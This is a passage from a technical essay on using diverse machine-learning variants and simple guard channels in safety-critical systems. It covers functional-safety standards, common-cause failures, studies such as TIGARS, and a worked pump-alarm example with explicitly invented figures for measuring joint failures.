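Wen and colleagues then tested renewal in the CARLA simulator, on eight routes with five runs each. They damaged a model every 8 seconds on average, far more often than in the calculation, and renewed one every 3 seconds. The car collided with another vehicle in 33 of 40 runs without periodic renewal and in none of the 40 runs with it. When they tried longer intervals on one route, the car collided in one of five runs with renewal every 5 seconds, two of five at 7 seconds and three of five at 9 seconds.

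The improvement from 33 collisions to none is the largest in any of these studies, but it does not come from differences in design. All three detectors were versions of YOLOv5 that differed in size, and the researchers did not test periodic renewal on one detector working alone in the simulator. Renewal also cannot correct a healthy model's ordinary mistakes, since a fresh copy repeats them.

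## What functional-safety guidance says about diverse AI components

A company that puts neural networks into a train or a car needs an argument that the system is safe enough. Functional safety is the part of that argument about whether protective functions, such as an automatic brake, work when needed. The general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles.

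These standards distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or programming. A second copy of a component protects against random failures, because two relays seldom wear out at the same time. But both copies contain the same design mistakes, so the standards accept diversity as a defence against systematic failures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. From experiments with conventional software, they conclude that a diverse pair of programs fails on average ten to a hundred times less often than a single program.

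A trained model's errors are systematic, so diversity is the relevant defence against them.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 10.2.4 covers redundancy, ensembles and diversity in about a page.

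The clause lists several forms of redundancy, using neural networks as its example. A developer can compare measurements with a mathematical model of the system, or repeat a computation and take a vote, though repetition catches only transient hardware faults. The clause also lists ensembles and N-version programming, which it describes as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. Machida's experiment showed that training models separately does not ensure this.

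TR 5469 recommends making redundancy more effective by combining it with diversity, and lists eight sources of diversity: development teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensing, self-checks and lastly "diversity of AI technology itself". Technique diversity therefore has official recognition, but only in those five words. The clause contains no guidance on which techniques to combine and no estimate of how much any of the eight sources helps.

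It also leaves open whether diversity metrics are suitable for choosing the members of a more robust ensemble, and Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments give good reason to doubt it. Under its guidance, developers who rely on redundancy in a safety argument may argue analytically that their networks have no common-cause failures, but they should support this with verification and validation and demonstrate the absence of such failures in simulation. No developer could literally meet that last requirement, because a finite number of simulated inputs can show at most that joint failures are rare.

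The preceding clause of TR 5469 describes a different kind of second component, a conventional program that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. This program is not trained, so it shares no training data with the model. It suits systems where engineers can calculate a safe range for the output, such as a motor's speed, but nobody can write equally simple limits for what counts as a pedestrian.

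### Ladkin's criticism and the planned successors

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to follow it, though courts may take it as a guide to accepted practice. He mainly objects to its description of an AI system as a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction.

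This description does not fit adaptive control. NASA modified an F-15 fighter so that a neural network could help the pilot keep control if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. In such a system, the learned component is part of the controller. It issues commands instead of answering queries, and it receives data on their effects from the aircraft's sensors.

Ladkin's argument is about architecture in general, but it has a consequence for diversity. Most voting experiments compare answers to separate inputs, whereas in a control loop each command changes the inputs that all the variants receive next. If the variants also keep learning in flight, their errors may overlap more than they did in testing.

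Ladkin also notes that the methods in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and that statistical evidence for safety software is controversial. These points favor including a small decision tree among the variants, since engineers can read its rules and check them one by one. A forest of several hundred trees is much harder to check this way.

ISO and IEC plan to follow the report with a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, registered in May 2024, will set requirements, while Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers architectures and all types of AI technology but does not mention diversity. The change from guidance to requirements could matter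 more than any change in content, because a developer who claims to follow a specification has to meet its requirements.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and hardware faults, and one clause covers choosing AI technologies and architectural measures. ISO decided to revise the document in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary for a series of full International Standards.

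### The beta factor

Common-cause analysis is the search for anything that could make several channels fail together. A channel is one of the redundant paths from input to output, such as a sensor with its own computer. For hardware, IEC 61508 expresses the result as a beta factor (β), the share of a channel's failures that strike all channels at once. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then approximately

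P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes and the second covers independent failures that coincide. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together once in a million demands if β is zero, but about 51 times in a million if β is 5%, almost entirely because of the first term. Even a small β therefore largely determines the reliability of a redundant system.

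Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist that covers, for example, whether the channels use different technologies and have separately routed cables. Typical results range from below 1% to about 10%. The method in Part 6 of the standard applies explicitly to hardware-related failures.

Applying such a value to Machida's digits would have greatly underestimated how many errors the network and the forest shared. With a β of 5%, a developer would expect the forest to share about 8 of the network's 109 errors, 5 through common causes and 3 by coincidence. The forest actually shared 82. The closest counterpart of β is Machida's overlap measure α, which was 75% here. If two hardware channels had a β of 75%, adding the second would reduce failures by only a quarter.

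A checklist designed for hardware can't be used to predict whether different AI models will make the same mistake. Using different technologies deserves credit when the parts wear out in different ways, as a relay and a transistor do. But a neural network and a forest of decision trees can both misread a smudged digit without anything having worn out, and separating their cables doesn't prevent that. BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for traffic signs covers only the model's own errors and assumes that developers deal with hardware failures elsewhere.

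A measured α also holds only under the test conditions. Even among Knight and Leveson's programs, it ranged from 0% to 100% across pairs. For learned models, it can change with the weather, an attacker's choices or retraining.

### Common causes that survive a change of technique

Replacing one of two networks with a support vector machine changes how the variant learns, but it can leave everything around the variant the same. Seven common causes can remain:

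| Common cause | Example of a joint failure | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No variant has ever seen a snow-covered sign | Data from separate collections |
| Labels | Annotators marked people in wheelchairs as vehicles | Separate labelling rules and annotators |
| Feature extraction | A program cuts out the wrong part of the picture before any variant sees it | Separate preprocessing |
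| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides a child | A second kind of sensor |
| Task definition | The list of classes has no entry for an overturned lorry | One variant names objects, another checks whether the road is clear |
| Software library | A faulty routine distorts every image while resizing it | Different software tools |
| Voter | A programming error makes the voter use outdated outputs | A voter simple enough to verify fully |

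*Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems* points out that machine learning can lower the cost of producing diverse software. Changing the technique is one of the cheapest ways to do this, since the same examples can train every variant. Removing the first two causes in the table takes a second set of examples, which can cost far more to collect and label.

Errors can overlap even when different companies build the models. In the July 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of language models came from OpenAI and Google, yet votes among three of their programs gave only 59% of the gain expected from independent failures. Shared training data are a plausible reason, because developers draw heavily on the same public code and text. Hard tests probably also account for part of the overlap.

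Training datasets also need to differ in which cases they leave out. Papernot and colleagues trained their models on separate sets of digits from the same collection, and adversarial examples still transferred between the models. Any case missing from the collection would have been missing from every set. Datasets from different countries or seasons are more likely to have different gaps.

### The TIGARS project

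In their notes for TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the safety of autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the value of diverse components depends mainly on how correlated their failures are. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance for developers, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov recommend diversity as a way to reduce the trust needed in any single learned component. But they advise against assuming that failures are independent, and want the correlation estimated from experimental data where possible. They also warn that diversity can make a system more complex and give attackers more ways in.

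The project's test vehicle, a modified golf cart, shows why even sensors that work on quite different physical principles need testing together, since both can have trouble in the same place. The cart measured distance with a stereo camera and with lidar, which uses laser pulses. One task of the lidar was to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot and stop the cart. In a laboratory test, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the lidar missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly, and they moved the obstacle so that the test could continue.

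The system also sometimes made the opposite mistake and judged an object at a safe distance to be too close. A single false brake command stopped the cart completely. The researchers proposed braking only after several brake signals in a row, which would prevent many false stops but delay the response to a real obstacle.

Retraining can create new joint failures. In another experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. However, nearly half of its roughly 1,700 remaining errors were new, because it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly.

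The researchers call these regression faults and found them in ensembles of networks too. Suppose a camera network reliably detects dark vehicles that the lidar tends to miss. If retraining raises the network's average accuracy but makes it worse on dark vehicles, the camera and lidar become more likely to miss the same vehicles. TIGARS did not test whether this happens between a camera and a lidar, but the researchers saw no evidence to rule it out. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap in failures again after each retraining, even if only one variant has changed.

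### The Barcelona group's cascade

In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), Aldomà, Brando and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center make a different case for diverse networks. They argue that limited accuracy is an obstacle to using deep networks in safety-critical systems, and that several specialised networks can work around it. They arrange the networks in a sequence instead of having them all vote on every input.

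An additional network, the meta-classifier, estimates the chance that the first network will classify the image correctly. If the estimate is above a threshold of at least 0.9, the system uses the first network's classification. Otherwise the image goes to a second network, trained on the images that the first meta-classifier rejected, and, if it is rejected again, to a third. If the last meta-classifier also rejects the image, the system outputs no classification and can trigger a safety measure, such as slowing down.

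The researchers tested the cascade on 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 7,892 | 4,738 | 0 |
| First network with its meta-classifier | 6,658 | 700 | 5,272 |
| Whole cascade | 8,094 | 1,003 | 3,533 |

The share of wrong answers fell from 37.5% to 7.9%, but the table shows that this drop came from withholding answers, not from the extra networks. The first meta-classifier alone cut the errors to 700. The second and third networks then made the system answer more often, adding 1,436 right answers and 303 wrong ones. Without the option to withhold answers, the cascade was right on 67.3% of the images, compared with 62.5% for the first network.

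The first network was also very weak. On half of the same test photographs, the EfficientNetB0 network in Gao, Wen and Machida's study was right 98.13% of the time on its own. Aldomà and colleagues note that their method would work with more accurate models, but did not test how large the gain would be.

The cascade also uses diversity differently from a vote, because once a meta-classifier lets a network answer, no other network checks the result. All 1,003 remaining errors are therefore silent. TIGARS found a related weakness in a small radio-controlled car, where one model decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner and passed the image to a specialist for that case. This did significantly better than a single model in early tests, but the first model sometimes chose the wrong specialist, and the other specialist could not correct the steering.

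## How to test whether the variants fail differently

To argue that diverse variants make a system safer, a developer needs to count how often they fail together on the inputs the system will receive. For example, a hypothetical alarm system for industrial pumps could use a neural network, a support vector machine and a decision tree. Every ten minutes, each variant receives the same summary of a pump's temperature, pressure and vibration, and classifies the pump's condition as "normal", "overheating", "leak" or "worn bearing".

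### Collecting the test data

The final test needs data that no variant was trained on and that the developer has not used to tune the variants, choose which ones to keep or pick the voting rule.

The developer should hold back all the readings from some pumps for the test, instead of random readings. Two readings from one failing bearing are nearly the same, so if one is in the training data, the other is an easy test. For the same reason, the test should include only one ten-minute record of each fault.

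Someone also has to establish the right answer for each record, preferably by opening the pump. If engineers label the records from the sensor readings, they may miss the same faults that the variants miss, and the test will then count a joint failure as three correct answers.

Suppose the developer collects 2,000 records from pumps with a fault and 8,000 from healthy ones. Faults are much rarer in service than in this sample, so the developer needs separate error rates for the two groups.

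### The table of counts

For every record, the developer saves each variant's answer. All the numbers below are invented:

| Variants making the error | Any wrong answer (10,000 records) | Missed fault (2,000 fault records) | False alarm (8,000 healthy records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,540 | 1,862 | 7,716 |
| Network only | 90 | 26 | 60 |
| Support vector machine only | 110 | 26 | 80 |
| Tree only | 120 | 20 | 90 |
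| Network and support vector machine | 50 | 24 | 24 |
| Network and tree | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Support vector machine and tree | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 40 | 22 | 10 |

A missed fault is a pump fault that a variant classified as "normal". The first column of counts also includes faults that a variant detected but misclassified, such as a leak reported as overheating.

Adding up the rows gives the number of errors each variant made. The network gave 200 wrong answers, the support vector machine 230 and the tree 210. They missed 80, 84 and 62 faults respectively.

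### Comparing joint failures with independence

Two independent variants with F₁ and F₂ errors in n tests would share about F₁ × F₂ / n of them:

| Variants failing together | Wrong answers expected | Wrong answers observed | Missed faults expected | Missed faults observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and support vector machine | 4.6 | 90 | 3.4 | 46 |
| Network and tree | 4.2 | 60 | 2.5 | 30 |
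| Support vector machine and tree | 4.8 | 70 | 2.6 | 34 |
| All three | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 22 |

The pairs include the records on which all three variants failed. The tree misses 3.1% of all faults, but it misses 38% of the faults that the network misses (30 of 80).

To check whether such an excess could be chance, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* divides it by the standard deviation expected under independence:

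Z = (observed − expected) / √( F₁F₂(n − F₁)(n − F₂) / (n²(n − 1)) )

For the faults that the network and the tree both miss, Z is (30 − 2.5)/1.52, or about 18. If the variants failed independently, Z would exceed 1.64 only about 5% of the time. When the expected number is as small as 2.5, an exact calculation is safer than this approximation, but here it would lead to the same conclusion.

A high Z shows that the variants fail together but not why, so the developer should look at each of the 22 faults that all three missed. If most of them come from one type of seal that was absent from the training data, adding examples of that seal will help more than adding a fourth technique.

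### Comparing the system with its best variant

The network is the most accurate variant, with 200 wrong answers. At least two variants were wrong on 140 records, so a majority vote gives 60 more right answers than the network. The vote corrects the 90 errors that only the network made, but adds 30 where the other two variants were wrong and outvoted the network. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

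Some of the vote's 140 failures are visible because the majority voter withholds its answer when no two variants agree. Suppose that all three variants gave the same wrong answer on 26 of these records, exactly two gave the same wrong answer on 76, and no two wrong answers matched on the other 38. The voter then makes 102 silent errors and withholds its answer 38 times. A unanimity rule would reduce the silent errors to 26 but withhold 434 answers.

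The alarm's main job, however, is to notice that something is wrong, and naming the fault matters less. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison for missed faults and false alarms:

| The alarm sounds if a fault is reported by | Missed faults, out of 2,000 | False alarms, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the network | 80 | 102 |
| the support vector machine | 84 | 126 |
| the tree | 62 | 120 |
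| at least two variants | 66 | 54 |
| the network or the tree | 30 | 204 |
| any of the three | 22 | 284 |

Of the three variants, the tree misses the fewest faults, and the two-out-of-three vote does no better. The difference of four faults could easily be chance, but the vote's clear advantage in overall accuracy does not extend to missed faults. The vote does halve the number of false alarms.

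Sounding the alarm when any variant reports a fault cuts missed faults from 62 to 22, but raises the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. With 144 records a day, that is about five false alarms per pump per day, compared with one under the two-out-of-three rule. Operators might soon ignore the alarm. The support vector machine contributes little here, since it catches only 8 faults that the other two both miss and adds 80 false alarms.

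A developer can also make a single variant miss fewer faults, but raise more false alarms, by lowering the confidence at which it reports a fault. The developer should therefore compare the "any of the three" rule with a tree or network adjusted to raise 284 false alarms as well. If that variant misses 22 faults or fewer, adding the other two has no benefit.

Once the developer has used this table to choose a rule, the table is no longer an unbiased test of that rule, so the final figures have to come from new records.

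### Operating conditions and sensor faults

Averages can conceal a condition in which the variants nearly always fail together. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 faults occurred while a pump was starting up and 1,700 during steady running:

| | Start-up (300 faults) | Steady running (1,700 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the network | 50 | 30 |
| Missed by the tree | 44 | 18 |
| Missed by both, expected if independent | 7.3 | 0.3 |
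| Missed by both, observed | 28 | 2 |
| Missed by all three | 21 | 1 |

The "any of the three" rule misses 7% of faults during start-up and 0.06% during steady running. Its average miss rate of 1.1% holds only if 15% of faults occur during start-up, as in the test. If the true share is 40%, the rule will miss about 2.8% of faults.

Splitting the data by condition also explains part of the overlap. Both variants miss more often during start-up, so the expected number of shared misses rises from 2.5 to 7.6 when it is calculated separately for each condition. The other 22 or so shared misses must have another cause, such as differences in difficulty within start-up or a gap in the training data.

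The next tests use conditions that the training data did not cover, such as another make of pump or a hotter season. Real examples may be scarce, but the developer can imitate sensor faults by altering recorded data. In separate tests, the developer can freeze the temperature reading at its last value, make the pressure reading drift, and set the vibration reading to zero. If a frozen temperature reading raises the number of pump faults that all three variants miss from 22 to 300, a second temperature sensor would improve the alarm more than another model would.

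### How many tests a rare joint failure needs

The invented variants fail together often enough for their joint failures to be counted. A developer with better variants may see no joint failures, but that does not show that the joint failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a joint failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

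| Tests without a joint failure | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. If a trial found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The last question also applies to labels.

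A single joint failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in 10,000 then takes 47,000 tests. To have a good chance of passing, the variants must also fail together much less often than claimed. If the true joint failure rate is one in 30,000, the chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a joint failure is 37%, and if the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

For the pump alarm, each of these tests requires a separate fault. A company whose pumps develop 500 faults a year would need 60 years to collect 30,000. Engineers can create faults on a test rig, but must then show that they resemble those that occur in service.

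#### Multiplying the separate error rates

About 300 tests without an error would support an error rate below 1% for each of the three variants. Multiplying the three limits gives a limit of one in a million for all three failing together, but only if their failures are independent. Testing that limit directly would take three million tests.

Multiplying the variants' miss rates assumes that they fail independently. In the invented data, the product is 0.04 × 0.042 × 0.031, or about one in 19,000, but all three variants missed one fault in 91. Without measuring the overlap, the developer can claim only that all three miss a fault no more often than the best variant does, which is 3.1% of the time here.

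#### Consecutive video frames

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. These frames amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, because if low sun hides a pedestrian from two detectors in one frame, it will probably still hide the pedestrian in the next.

Suppose the 30,000 frames show 200 separate scenes of 150 frames each. If the detectors always succeed or fail on a whole scene, the recording contains 200 tests, and the limit after a perfect result is 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 0.01%. With partial dependence, the number of tests that the recording is worth is roughly

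n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between joint failures in frames of the same scene. Even if ρ is only 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 400 tests. Scenes from one drive can also resemble each other, because they share the weather, the road and the condition of the lens.

### The limits of testing

Some safety requirements are far too strict for any such test to support. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a requirement of fewer than one failure in a trillion hours for a processor used in urban trains.

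They asked how much confidence a period without failures can justify. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but that confidence needs its own evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must almost believe in the million hours before testing begins.

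A good record on earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the ninth system still has a one in ten chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to diversity too. Low overlap between the variants' failures in earlier systems does not make low overlap nearly certain in the next, and measuring the overlap directly brings back the original problem of testing for rare failures.

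Changing the system after a failure also creates doubt. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining raises the same doubt, as the regression faults in the TIGARS project showed. Rerunning the old tests can reveal such faults, but a claim about the new version's joint failure rate needs new records. Retraining repeatedly until the old tests go well in effect uses them for training.

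In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered the main message of their original paper still valid after twenty years. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they denied having fixed it at about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as other researchers often claimed. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results then depended on the simulator and the program that decides which answers are right. If inspectors wrongly record one faulty pump in 1,000 as healthy, even a million records can't support a claim of one missed fault in 10,000.

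IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, contains the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most demanding safety level, while another acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

If testing can't show that several complex models are reliable enough together, a simpler second component may help. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it infeasible to understand learned components as thoroughly as critical systems require. They recommend trusting these components less and guarding them with simpler ones that engineers can check properly.

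*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) had already shown how such a guard makes reliability easier to calculate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

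Let channel A be the complex one and channel B the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. Then

P(both channels fail) ≤ pA × pB

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The formula is conservative because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. A difficult input can make A more likely to fail, but it can't make B imperfect, because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the input. A's probability of failure can therefore be multiplied by B's probability of being imperfect. Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels, however, leaves out the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's model.

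In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and a doubt about one can be a doubt about the other. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood the requirements, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of anything that could defeat both channels:

P(both channels fail) ≤ C + pA × pB

The limit is 2 in 100,000 with the values they consider plausible for a well-designed system: 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. Half of the limit comes from C, and improving the channels would not reduce that half.

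The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to trigger the safe action alone. In a majority vote among three variants, two complex models could outvote a perfect simple one.
- Developers must measure pA with tests that match real use. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 1 in 10,000.
- The channels should share as little as possible. If both rely on one temperature sensor that is frozen during 1 in 1,000 faults, C is at least 1 in 1,000, and the second channel has gained almost nothing.
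- The claim of perfection does not survive a single relevant failure in the final tests. The engineers must then replace the channel.

The formula covers only missed faults. A simple channel that can sound the alarm can also add false alarms, which the designer has to weigh separately.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows what a simple channel should check. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. Another component monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions directly related to safety, such as the fuel in each tank, rather than whether another component follows its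 specification.

### Could a small decision tree be the simple channel?

A small decision tree looks like a good candidate, because a computer can check its answer to every possible input. A tree with 12 leaves divides all possible inputs into 12 groups, each with a single answer. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) uses this property to prove whether a tree or an ensemble of trees meets a stated requirement. The method was practical for up to 25 trees when the inputs had few measurements.

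Another useful property is robustness, which means that no change to a particular input below a given size can alter the answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that checking this for a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size. For ensembles of trees, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

But these proofs concern the tree's answers, and a pump can fail in ways that the tree's rule does not describe. Suppose the tree learned to report overheating above 92°C. A tool can prove that the tree does so at every pressure and vibration level, but not that bearings are safe below 92°C. If all the training pumps used one type of oil, and bearings with another type seize at 88°C, the tree will miss the fault even though it follows its rule.

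Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction for ordinary software, where a proof is only as good as the specification. The problem is harder for a learned tree because nobody has written a specification of what every fault looks like in the sensor readings. If engineers could write one, they would have little need to learn the rule from examples. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool that can check many kinds of requirement, but somebody still has to supply them.

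In the invented test data, the pump alarm's tree missed 62 faults, so it is certainly imperfect and pB is 1. The formula then gives a limit of pA, the network's own miss rate, with no credit for the tree. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extended the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a tree that misses 3% of faults is far from quasi-perfect too. The tree may still be useful as an ordinary variant, and the developer can measure its contribution by counting joint failures.

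A decision tree could fill this role if engineers gave it a narrower task. They might train one to find promising thresholds, then choose a limit they can justify from the bearing's design, such as sounding the alarm whenever the temperature exceeds 85°C. The claim of perfection would then cover one well-understood hazard and rest on engineering knowledge and proof, so it would matter little whether a learning algorithm or an engineer came up with the rule.

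The narrower task also limits the benefit. Suppose that 70% of dangerous faults cause overheating that this rule should detect, and that the network misses 1 in 1,000 faults of every kind. With the same values for C and pB as before, the limit is 2 in 100,000 for the overheating faults but remains 1 in 1,000 for the rest. The overall limit is

0.7 × 0.00002 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00031

or about 3 in 10,000. The simple rule reduces the limit to about a third of the network's own miss rate, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the rule does not cover.
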